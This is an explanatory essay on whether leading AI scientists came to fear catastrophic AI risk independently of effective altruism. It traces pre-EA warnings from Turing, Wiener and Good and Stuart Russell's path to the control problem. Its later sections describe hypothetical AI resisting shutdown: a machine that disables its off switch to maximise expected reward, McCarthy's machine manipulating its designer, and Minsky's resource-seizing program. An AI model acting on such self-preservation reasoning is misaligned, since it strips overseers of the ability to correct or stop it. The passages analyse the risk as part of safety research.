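# Leading AI scientists who came to fear catastrophic risk without effective altruism

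## What is being asked, and what counts as a tie to effective altruism

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are three of the most senior scientists in artificial intelligence. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. All three warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that the worst cases include human extinction or a permanent loss of control over machines. Many people associate such warnings with effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. None of the three came from that movement, though people dispute how much that proves.

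One side thinks a single funded movement produced the fear. In *Doom, Inc*, an investigation for the Canadian business site The Logic, Brownell (2023) described the open letters that Hinton and Bengio had signed as part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to convince lawmakers and the public. Her case rested largely on money and overlapping personnel. Cruder versions of this argument followed. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, believed a billion-dollar network of EA donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported on a memo they had obtained, which was circulating in the White House by September 2026. In it, an outside political adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline".

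On the other side, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to Hinton and Bengio as scientists who began raising the alarm in 2023 with no AI company behind them, though this is true of Hinton only from the day he resigned from Google. But Alexander is rebutting a different charge, that AI companies invented the danger to sell products or capture their regulators, and some of the evidence against that charge is weak against the one about EA. To show that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was worried long before he had a company, Alexander cites a 62-page record of a strategy discussion from October 2013. The other participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central figure of the rationalist community. The record shows that Amodei did not make up the risk for profit, but it also links him to the people critics of EA have in mind.

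The movement's admirers sometimes make the same causal claim as its enemies. At an EA conference in New York in October 2026, the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes said that without the movement's AI safety pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously" (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). The White House memo makes the same claim about what would have happened without the movement, but as a criticism rather than as praise. Whether the claim is true doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a worry spread by a paid campaign can be correct, and one that three distinguished scientists reach independently can be mistaken.

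### The movement and its older neighbours

Effective altruists try to work out, using evidence and arithmetic, how a person can do the most good with their time or money. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Giving What We Can and a careers-advice project, 80,000 Hours, later needed a shared legal entity, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill's paper *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates the term to that vote. In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman was still leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" in a blog post titled *A Name for a Movement?*, and he did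 not add a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism" until February 2013. So late 2011 is the earliest date for a movement under that name, and 2013 is a safer date for one that a computer scientist might have heard of.

Sources disagree about when AI became important to EA. The first-person timeline *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* includes a weekend retreat of the Centre in 2013 where people debated which cause was best, with global poverty and animal welfare among the candidates. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), made AI safety a priority area in 2016. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* gives that date too, but argues that EA had cared most about AI from its inception and played this down to attract recruits and donations. The two accounts can be reconciled if people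 who worried about AI were in the movement from the start and the large sums and official priority came later. The later date probably matters more when asking what could have influenced a professor of computer science. EA still covers more than AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, told AFP, in a story carried by eNCA, that global health and development has for many years received much more of the money.

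The rationalist community is older than effective altruism. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a blogger who has known many of its members from early on, dates it to the blog Overcoming Bias, around 2006 or 2007. Yudkowsky later created LessWrong, a site for people who want to reason with less bias. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which focused on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people shared both the rationalists' aim of thinking better and the effective altruists' aim of doing more good. Futurists and rationalists also used the name before the movement did. A futurist wiki had a page on "effective altruism" in January 2003, whose author thought that working towards the technological singularity was the most effectively altruistic thing one could do, and Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective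 altruist" once in 2007.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument for AI catastrophe to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, six years before EA had a name, with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made millions in technology. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) traces Bostrom's ideas back to an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California, which Bostrom joined in 1996. The Extropians looked forward to superintelligence as a way to end disease and death. Khatchadourian credits Bostrom with applying the rigor of analytic philosophy to a disorganized set of ideas from the fringes of academia.

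Critics tend to group all of this together. Rao deliberately speaks of one "EA formation". Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* uses "REL nexus" for rationalists, effective altruists and long-termists (people who give great weight to the interests of distant generations), and Brownell cites an acronym, TESCREAL, that covers seven philosophies. Talking Points Memo openly offers its label as a convenience, and it is reasonable shorthand for who knows whom in 2026. But it doesn't help establish what caused what, because it combines two different counterfactuals.

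Without EA, there would have been no Giving What We Can, Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy grants, but Bostrom would still have had James Martin's money and Yudkowsky his blog. *Superintelligence*, or something like it, might well still have been written. Removing Bostrom and Yudkowsky as well would make a far bigger difference, since much of EA's own interest in AI came from them. That would leave only the scientists who would have found the problem in their own work, in science fiction or in older warnings from people like Alan Turing. A researcher who became frightened on reading Bostrom in 2014 is therefore decent evidence that concern could have spread without EA, but no evidence that it could have spread without Bostrom. Salon (2024) distinguished the two movements but credited "Rationalism" and "Effective Altruism" jointly with first developing the story of AI doom,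 which leaves open what either would have managed alone.

### Five kinds of tie, and why their dates matter

"Tied to effective altruism" can mean at least five things:

- Self-identification: the person says that they are an effective altruist.
- Funding: EA donors pay for the person's research, institute or salary.
- An organisational role: the person holds a job, a board seat or an advisory post in an EA organisation.
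- An intellectual source: the person took the argument from EA writing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the awkward cases here, because effective altruists adopted their work without having produced it.
- Personal contact: friends, colleagues, students or relatives in the movement brought the argument to the person.

People often have some of these ties without the others. Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both say they are not effective altruists. Yet Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, and Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, relays Time magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties. Judged only by self-identification, the Amodeis are outside the movement, though ties of contact and money would put them near its centre.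 Bengio told Brownell that he does not identify as an effective altruist, which rules out the first kind of tie but leaves the other four to check.

A tie that a scientist formed after becoming worried cannot have caused the worry. Brownell gives an example, though it concerns a campaigner rather than a scientist. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian group on AI governance, used to think climate change was the defining issue of the age. In 2015 he began reading books that changed his mind, including *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom co-edited and to which Yudkowsky contributed an essay. In 2022 L'Allié received two grants, of US$87,000 and US$17,000, from a fund linked to EA. The grants came too late to explain his concern, though someone who saw only the grants would credit EA money. His earlier reading points instead to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so his concern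 might well survive the first counterfactual but would be less likely to survive the second.

The rule has limits. Money that arrives after the worry can still determine what the worried person does next, and L'Allié says the grants helped his organisation get started. Worries are also hard to date. A public statement shows only that a concern had begun by then, and people do not remember very well when they changed their minds, so documents from the time are better evidence than interviews years later. Influence can also pass through a third person. Bengio has described a book by Russell as a turning point in his own awareness of the risk, and Open Philanthropy has funded Russell's research centre. Those grants could connect EA to Bengio through Russell's centre only if they came before Russell's concern, in which case Bengio's lack of any direct tie would count for less.

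### What might or might not have arisen

"Concern about AI safety" covers at least four things, and EA could have been dispensable for some and essential for others.

The first is private concern, a scientist coming to believe that the danger is real, which requires only an argument and someone willing to listen to it. A public warning also needs someone to draft the letter and collect the names. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, told Brownell how he was asked to sign one. In 2023 he had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that called for a pause in training more powerful systems. Two months later the institute's president invited him to sign a second statement, on the risk of extinction, in an email whose subject line asked him to join Hinton, Bengio and Amodei. Hinton and Bengio may have reached their views entirely by themselves, but it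 took an organisation to recruit others using their names. (The institute says that it is not affiliated with EA and has taken nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020.) Brena declined. He had joined the first public warning because he was worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data, not because he feared extinction, and he thought the talk of extinction poorly founded.

A research programme needs salaries, students and problems that a doctoral candidate can finish. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that EA funding had probably had some influence on which junior researchers entered the field. Safety practice inside companies, meaning how they test and monitor their own systems, depends on who works there and whether anyone listens to them. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei described OpenAI's technical safety team as himself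 and Paul Christiano, with a third person on the way. One or two people with EA connections could make a great difference to a team that small, but not to the opinions of a whole profession.

For each of these, one can ask whether it would have arisen without EA, and if so, how soon and on what scale. Brandes's remark in New York answers the first question with a claim so strong that a single well-documented scientist who took the risk seriously for unconnected reasons is enough to refute it as stated. Scribner's formula, that EA "helped shape and fund parts of the AI safety movement", is mostly about scale, and no number of independent scientists would refute it. The question of timing is the hardest, since EA grew in the same years in which AI was getting much better. When Khatchadourian visited Bostrom's institute in 2015, the people who said AI was no problem tended to be those who worked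 on it, and one of their reasons, which no longer holds, was that the systems of the day could barely guide a robot to open a door. Some of the later rise in concern must be due to progress in AI, and anyone who attributes all of it to EA has to explain why that progress made no difference.

Warnings from before 2011 can show that people can reach the idea without EA, though a warning that nobody acted on is weak evidence about scale. Case histories of individual scientists can show that a route exists, but not how common it is, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell attract study precisely for having become worried. Their three histories would read the same if a thousand of their colleagues had heard the same arguments and been unconvinced. Some colleagues were unconvinced, including Richard Sutton, another pioneer of the field, who told Brownell that he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and did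 not see an argument.

Surveys correct for that because they also count researchers who aren't worried. But the survey Alexander relies on, with answers from 1,580 researchers, dates from 2024, when EA had been active for more than a decade, and the movement's influence on the answers can't be separated out. Funding records show who paid for what and when, which is most of what one needs to judge scale. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, grants that many groups warning about AI are well funded but objects that their loudest critics have money and motives too. The records don't show who else might have paid. James Martin, for example, funded Bostrom's institute in 2005, before anyone went by the name "effective altruist".

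China is the closest available comparison because it has a large AI industry and much less of an EA presence, but it is a poor control. Chinese scientists read Western papers and meet Western colleagues, so EA can influence them indirectly. China also differs from the West in many other ways that affect whether a worried engineer speaks publicly.

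## The historical record: warnings by scientists before effective altruism existed

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out what a computer is before anyone had built one, considered the prospect of machines surpassing people in two BBC radio talks around 1951, sixty years before effective altruism had a name. He gave one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on the discussion programme The '51 Society. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early warnings on the rationalist site LessWrong, quotes the talk's conclusion that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control".

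The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, went out on 15 May 1951. Turing mainly argued that one could reasonably call a digital computer a brain, but he also asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they did. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his answer. People might keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Much of what scientists wrote about the danger over the next fifty years raised objections to the idea that people could rely on switching the machines off.

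### Why not just turn it off?

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people with the power to stop a machine might lack the information to see when they should. His example was an existing checkers program that kept a record of its games and adjusted how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Its programmers could in principle work out why it played as it did, but perhaps not until long after the game was over. Wiener compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel where their limbs are.

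He then turned to the goal the machine is given. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he finds out that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also gave a military example. A machine that controls nuclear weapons can't learn from real nuclear wars, so it has to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. He therefore advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is a clear early statement of what people now call the control problem, or alignment, which is the problem of ensuring that machines more capable than people still do what people want. In Wiener's version, the problem can arise even if the machine is only faster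 than people and not more intelligent.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, supplied the argument for machines that are more intelligent. He published it in 1965, but it was older than that: flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces his note that it came from talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute reprints the main passage in MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, and it has four steps:

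1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still. There would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

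The second step follows from the definition. The third doesn't quite follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. If the difficulty rises faster than the designer's ability, the process stalls, though Good asserted that it wouldn't. The warning is in a subordinate clause of the fourth step. He had been blunter in 1959, writing in a passage that lukeprog quotes that the explosion would lead either to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

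In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In lukeprog's extract from the paper, the machine recommends who should operate its off switch, sees that they are well paid, picks older men who aren't afraid of losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

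The best-known example comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, but it survives only secondhand. According to a textbook passage reprinted by MIRI, Minsky once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the resources of Earth to build bigger computers. The program would need no desire for power to do this, because more computing helps with almost any goal, even a harmless one. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, in which the machine converts the whole solar system, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. Without a date or a text by Minsky himself, the story is better evidence of the ideas circulating among AI researchers than of what he feared.

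Bill Joy's case is much better documented. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he dates his unease to a day in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil also gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most described people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". When he turned the page, he found that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had gravely injured a friend of his. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that the argument still deserved an answer.

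Joy himself added the worry about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might copy itself, and a small group could make one with knowledge alone. He raised this with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but Joy wasn't reassured. Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, reports that Joy called for a wider public discussion and even raised the possibility of voluntarily giving up some lines of research.

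None of these people could have got the idea from effective altruism, but they got much of it from each other and from a few common sources. Turing and Good were wartime colleagues. Turing and Wiener both referred to Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had predicted in 1863 that machines would come to rule. Joy was not an AI researcher, and he was reacting to Kurzweil and to the roboticist Hans Moravec. So there were fewer independent discoveries than names. The timeline's compiler was also looking for precursors, and left out anyone who considered the danger and dismissed it. To find those people, one has to look at what AI researchers concluded when they met to discuss the danger.

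### Two meetings

In June 1972 ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, spent five days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como discussing the social implications of their work. Donald Michie, who ran the AI department at Edinburgh, organised the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. He had been another of Good's friends at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. The group's list of risks included loss of control "through inability to understand complex systems", city networks that disregarded human values, help for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. In a questionnaire, Michie also asked, among other things, whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate takeover.

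In 1972, Michie put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Michie (1973) reports in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that, of those who answered the question on takeover, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". He doesn't report how many skipped the question or how he chose the 67.

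Almost nothing came of it. The group signed a conclusion that the social consequences were increasingly important, but it committed nobody to further work. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study. He tried to reconvene the group in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time to find the money and the people. By then he corresponded on the subject mainly with Lord Balfour, a banker and the only one of the ten from outside the field, who had already warned him that the others showed little interest.

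The second meeting was more official. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Thomas Dietterich and Sebastian Thrun. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were not on it. Under its terms of reference, which cited Good's intelligence explosion, the panel was to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The panel was therefore a fair test of what leading researchers thought of the argument when asked to consider it.

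The panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that dealt with the question proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention back to nearer problems such as privacy and malicious software. A minority of panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and study how likely it was. The panel also agreed that it would be worth learning how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running review of that name back to the panel, but the review began five years later and covers AI's effects on society in general.

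### Why nobody built anything

Between Turing's talks and the end of the century, the warnings led to articles, a poll and a conference, but no laboratory, regular source of grants or known career devoted to keeping control of intelligent machines. The association Good proposed was never formed, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed his proposal for forty years. The first organisations with staff working on the problem were Yudkowsky's institute, founded in 2000, and Bostrom's. Both predate effective altruism but helped inspire its later interest in AI.

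The participants' explanation was that it was too early. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said so at Serbelloni, and had told Michie beforehand that human-level machines might take five years or five hundred. He foresaw that if a self-improving machine were built to make its designer press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. But he thought the existing attempts were too primitive to be dangerous, and he expected AI to help people choose policies when the time came.

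The poll counts against this explanation, at least for 1972. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that respondents were divided roughly evenly between expecting human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, and later than that. If those who expected it within 20 years did nothing, its remoteness can't be the only reason. The explanation fits 2009 better. By then, Horvitz and Selman wrote, AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Researchers' mood changed around 2014, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work, according to Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*.

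Powell thinks the plea that it was too early was disingenuous, and points to money as the motive. While Michie was planning Serbelloni, the mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research for the government, and Michie knew the verdict would go against him. Michie's first proposal had been entirely about threats. The meeting's eventual list included about as many benefits as threats, and the title changed from the "social responsibility" of researchers to the "social implications" of research. The timing fits, but Powell says only that Lighthill's review might have influenced Michie. The review also can't explain the Americans' position, since Lighthill didn't control their grants.

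Ridicule probably played some part. The 2009 panel discussed loss of control as an idea people had got from novels, films and futurists, and Selman's slides say that its members found the warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". Joy admitted that he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until someone he respected told him otherwise. But Good, McCarthy and Michie all discussed machines surpassing people under their own names and remained prominent. If ridicule mattered, it more likely kept younger people from choosing the subject, which would leave little historical evidence.

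The remaining explanation for the neglect is that researchers had nothing technical to work on. Wiener could say what would go wrong but offered no method for preventing it. The Serbelloni group did have ideas, such as procedures for auditing programs and programs that would explain other programs, and the 2009 panel was interested in verification. A funder could have paid for work on any of these. It might not have helped much, since the Serbelloni researchers mostly worked on programs built from explicit rules. The field later largely abandoned those for neural networks, which learn from data and are much harder to read. Still, a field without a technical framework normally gets one by paying people to look for it, so the lack of one was partly a result of the neglect.

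### The physicists and the biologists

Other scientists have organised against dangers in their own work without a philanthropic movement to prompt them. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had his patent on it kept secret. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, he asked fellow physicists to stop publishing on the subject, but a French group published anyway. That summer he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb project. In June 1945 Szilard and six colleagues in Chicago, led by James Franck, wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city and predicted an arms race. The United States bombed Hiroshima two months later.

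This effort failed at prevention but was fairly successful at building institutions. By the end of 1945 the Chicago scientists had founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which is still published, and physicists were lobbying in Washington. In 1946 they helped get atomic energy placed under a civilian commission instead of the army.

In July 1974, before anything had gone wrong, the biologist Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. Most researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work in the United States, made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

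Horvitz and Selman had this precedent in mind and held their own meeting at Asilomar in February 2009, though they said they chose the site mainly because it is "a fabulous place". They said the parallel failed because biologists in 1975 had just learned to modify genetic material and urgently needed to decide what to do about it, whereas AI had been advancing gradually for decades.

AI researchers seem to have lacked a concrete danger to organise around, rather than the means to organise. AI in 1972 was a small field in which the leading people knew one another and a few government bodies paid for much of the work, so a letter like Berg's would have been easy enough to circulate, but it would have had no specific work to ask people to stop. Berg could name the experiments, and Szilard could point to fission, which laboratories in several countries had reproduced within weeks. Michie's colleagues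 feared machines that nobody knew how to build, and Wiener's closest example was a machine that played checkers. The biologists also had a funder willing to enforce their rules, and Hiroshima made the public listen to the physicists. Two famous examples can't prove that scientists usually organise once a danger is concrete, but they make it unsurprising that AI researchers didn't organise without one.

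The record is fairly clear that scientists kept arriving at the idea that machines might escape control, and kept publishing it, for half a century before effective altruism existed. The response of institutions is just as clear up to 2009, when the field's leaders considered the argument and mostly set it aside. The record can't show what they would have done next without effective altruism. The missing condition had been systems that worked well enough to worry about, and these began to appear in the early 2010s, just as the movement was getting started.

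## Stuart Russell: from a textbook question to the control problem

By 2013, Stuart Russell had come to believe that AI might endanger humanity. Long before then, he was already asking what would happen if AI succeeded. Enough documents survive to check much of his own account, which is useful because the date alone is consistent with either progress in AI or the rise of effective altruism as the cause of his concern.

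### His own account

Russell tells the story in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers on the control problem. Soon after moving to Berkeley in the 1980s, he read novels by David Lodge, who had bought Russell's parents' house in Birmingham. In *Small World*, a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question dismays the panellists, who have been more concerned with winning arguments than with truth. It occurred to Russell that one could ask the leaders of AI a similar question: "What if you succeed?"

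Russell and Peter Norvig closed the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell says that it raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. Two passages in his slides for a later talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, appear to come from that section. They support his account and suggest that he was asking about the outcome in 1995 but did not yet fear it. One is the Lodge story, with the question worded a little differently. In the other, Russell and Norvig remark that nobody they know of would rather reduce the planet to a cinder than preserve civilisation, but that some futurists, including Hans Moravec, thought humanity's survival might matter less once it had produced something more intelligent. That passage ends, "Something to think about,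 anyway."

In the late 1990s he organised a workshop, "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that few of his colleagues wanted to discuss the long-term effects of major advances. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, recorded this in its notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He writes in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he was convinced that the issue was "possibly the most important question facing humanity".

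That November he gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to an audience of mostly retired people. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, aliens visit, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose AI because it could help people avoid extinction, live forever and travel faster than light. Then he asked the audience to imagine aliens announcing that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said this would cause pandemonium, whereas the response to superintelligent AI had been underwhelming.

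In August 2013, before Dulwich, Russell chaired a panel at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, in Beijing. His slides for it, *The Future of AI*, already contain his best-known line, that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". He slightly misremembers Dulwich as the first time he tried out these ideas in public, though he may have meant the first time before a lay audience. The slides, written at the time, confirm when he became convinced and show that he took the argument to his colleagues before he took it to the public.

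The idea for a solution came later, on a winter evening in 2014, according to Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, while Russell was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that the music made him think the purpose of AI must be to improve the quality of human experience, and then that AI doesn't know what that quality is. He was already worried by then, so the episode explains his research programme rather than his fear.

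### What he had read and whom he knew

The 2010 edition of the textbook has three and a half pages on whether success in AI might mean the end of the human race. MIRI reprints much of the discussion. Russell and Norvig give the example of a machine designed to minimise human suffering, whose best plan is to kill everyone, since people will always find a way to suffer. They describe a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that designers should build in a desire not to harm humans from the start, and should expect their designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. They also cite the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that year that even a harmless-looking chess program could pose a risk to society.

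At least three years before the date Russell gives for his conviction, a textbook he co-wrote presented an argument from the rationalist community and credited it. This is the most important evidence against treating him as wholly independent, but it doesn't show which co-author had read Yudkowsky or whether Russell was persuaded. In *Human Compatible*, he recalls that by 2010 many people had finally begun to consider the danger, but that they were mostly outsiders to AI research.

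The Beijing panel included Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The other panelists were Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at Bath, who described the session in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013). They argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Thrun was extremely optimistic. Bryson recalled that Russell wanted AI researchers to get their act together as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists. Russell organized the panel himself, so he knew of Bostrom's institute by the summer of 2013, but it is unclear whether he became convinced of the risk before or after he met its members.

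The other contacts are easier to place, because the earliest dates for most of them fall after his conviction:

- By 28 February 2014 he was advising Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced his appointment together with that of the philosopher Peter Singer, whom it introduced as a leading figure in effective altruism. The announcement has no date, so he may have joined during 2013.
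- On the same day in February he spoke to GiveWell. This is the first documented conversation between him and people who worked for an EA organisation.
- By July 2015 he was on the board of the Future of Life Institute, according to Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*. The institute also recommended him for a grant of $342,727, which Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research* lists.
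- In 2016 he published a list of research problems, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, and Open Philanthropy paid to launch his Berkeley centre, as MIRI (2016) reported.

In the GiveWell conversation, the movement was asking Russell for advice. Alexander Berger, then a research analyst, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, asked him whether AI risk deserved attention. Russell told them that the field lacked a technical framework for studying the problem, and suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two on a retreat to devise one. He thought government agencies were unlikely to fund the work until a framework existed. He recommended four other people to talk to, including Bostrom, and Horvitz and Selman, who had run the sceptical panel of 2009.

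He also used Bostrom's paperclip argument, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Russell pointed out that teaching a machine by rewards doesn't avoid this, since somebody still has to define when it gets the reward. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out later that year, too late to have convinced him, but Bostrom had been using the example since 2003. Russell has always been open about drawing on others' arguments. In December 2014 he wrote that the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and others remained largely unchallenged, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). A few months later, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that "the community" had gradually refined its arguments over the previous few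 years, and used the paperclip example to illustrate the most convincing one.

If effective altruism had never existed, little in this story would change before 2014. It is much harder to say what would have happened without Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Russell could have found the core of the argument in Wiener, whom he credits in *Human Compatible* with pointing out the flaw in 1960, or in Good, whom he quoted in Beijing. He also had his own reason to worry more in 2013 than in 1995. He told GiveWell that the case for putting the subject off had weakened over the previous five to ten years because AI was advancing so fast. Judging by the dates, I think progress in AI made an old question urgent and other people's arguments sharpened it, but Russell names no single cause.

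### Why a machine with a fixed objective resists correction

Russell traces the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Other fields use the same model. Control engineers minimise a cost function, and economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit. The model works as long as the objective is right. If the objective leaves out something people value, the best plan often pushes that thing to an extreme, because the objective doesn't penalise doing so.

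People would then want to switch the machine off, but a capable enough machine has a reason to prevent that. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 points, and that it calculates a 40% chance of someone switching it off first. Its expected score is 0.6 × 10 = 6 if it leaves the switch alone, and 10 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan unless doing so loses it more than 4 points. People's reasons for wanting to stop the machine don't affect the calculation, because nothing in the objective refers to them.

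In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell quotes Yann LeCun's view that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that his argument doesn't require such an instinct. Staying switched on is a subgoal of almost any objective, because it is hard for an AI to achieve anything once it is switched off. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand them perfectly well and still have an objective that gives them no weight.

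These replies show that a machine could behave this way, but not that real ones will. To do so, the machine has to foresee the switch and have some means of interfering with it. Similarly, Russell told Quanta Magazine that a program that had learned to play Atari games couldn't tamper with its own score because it could act only inside the game, but that a machine acting in the real world might be able to.

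### What changes when the machine is uncertain

Russell's remedy is to build machines that pursue people's objectives without knowing exactly what those are, and that learn about them from what people do. He had already spent years working on two parts of this for other reasons.

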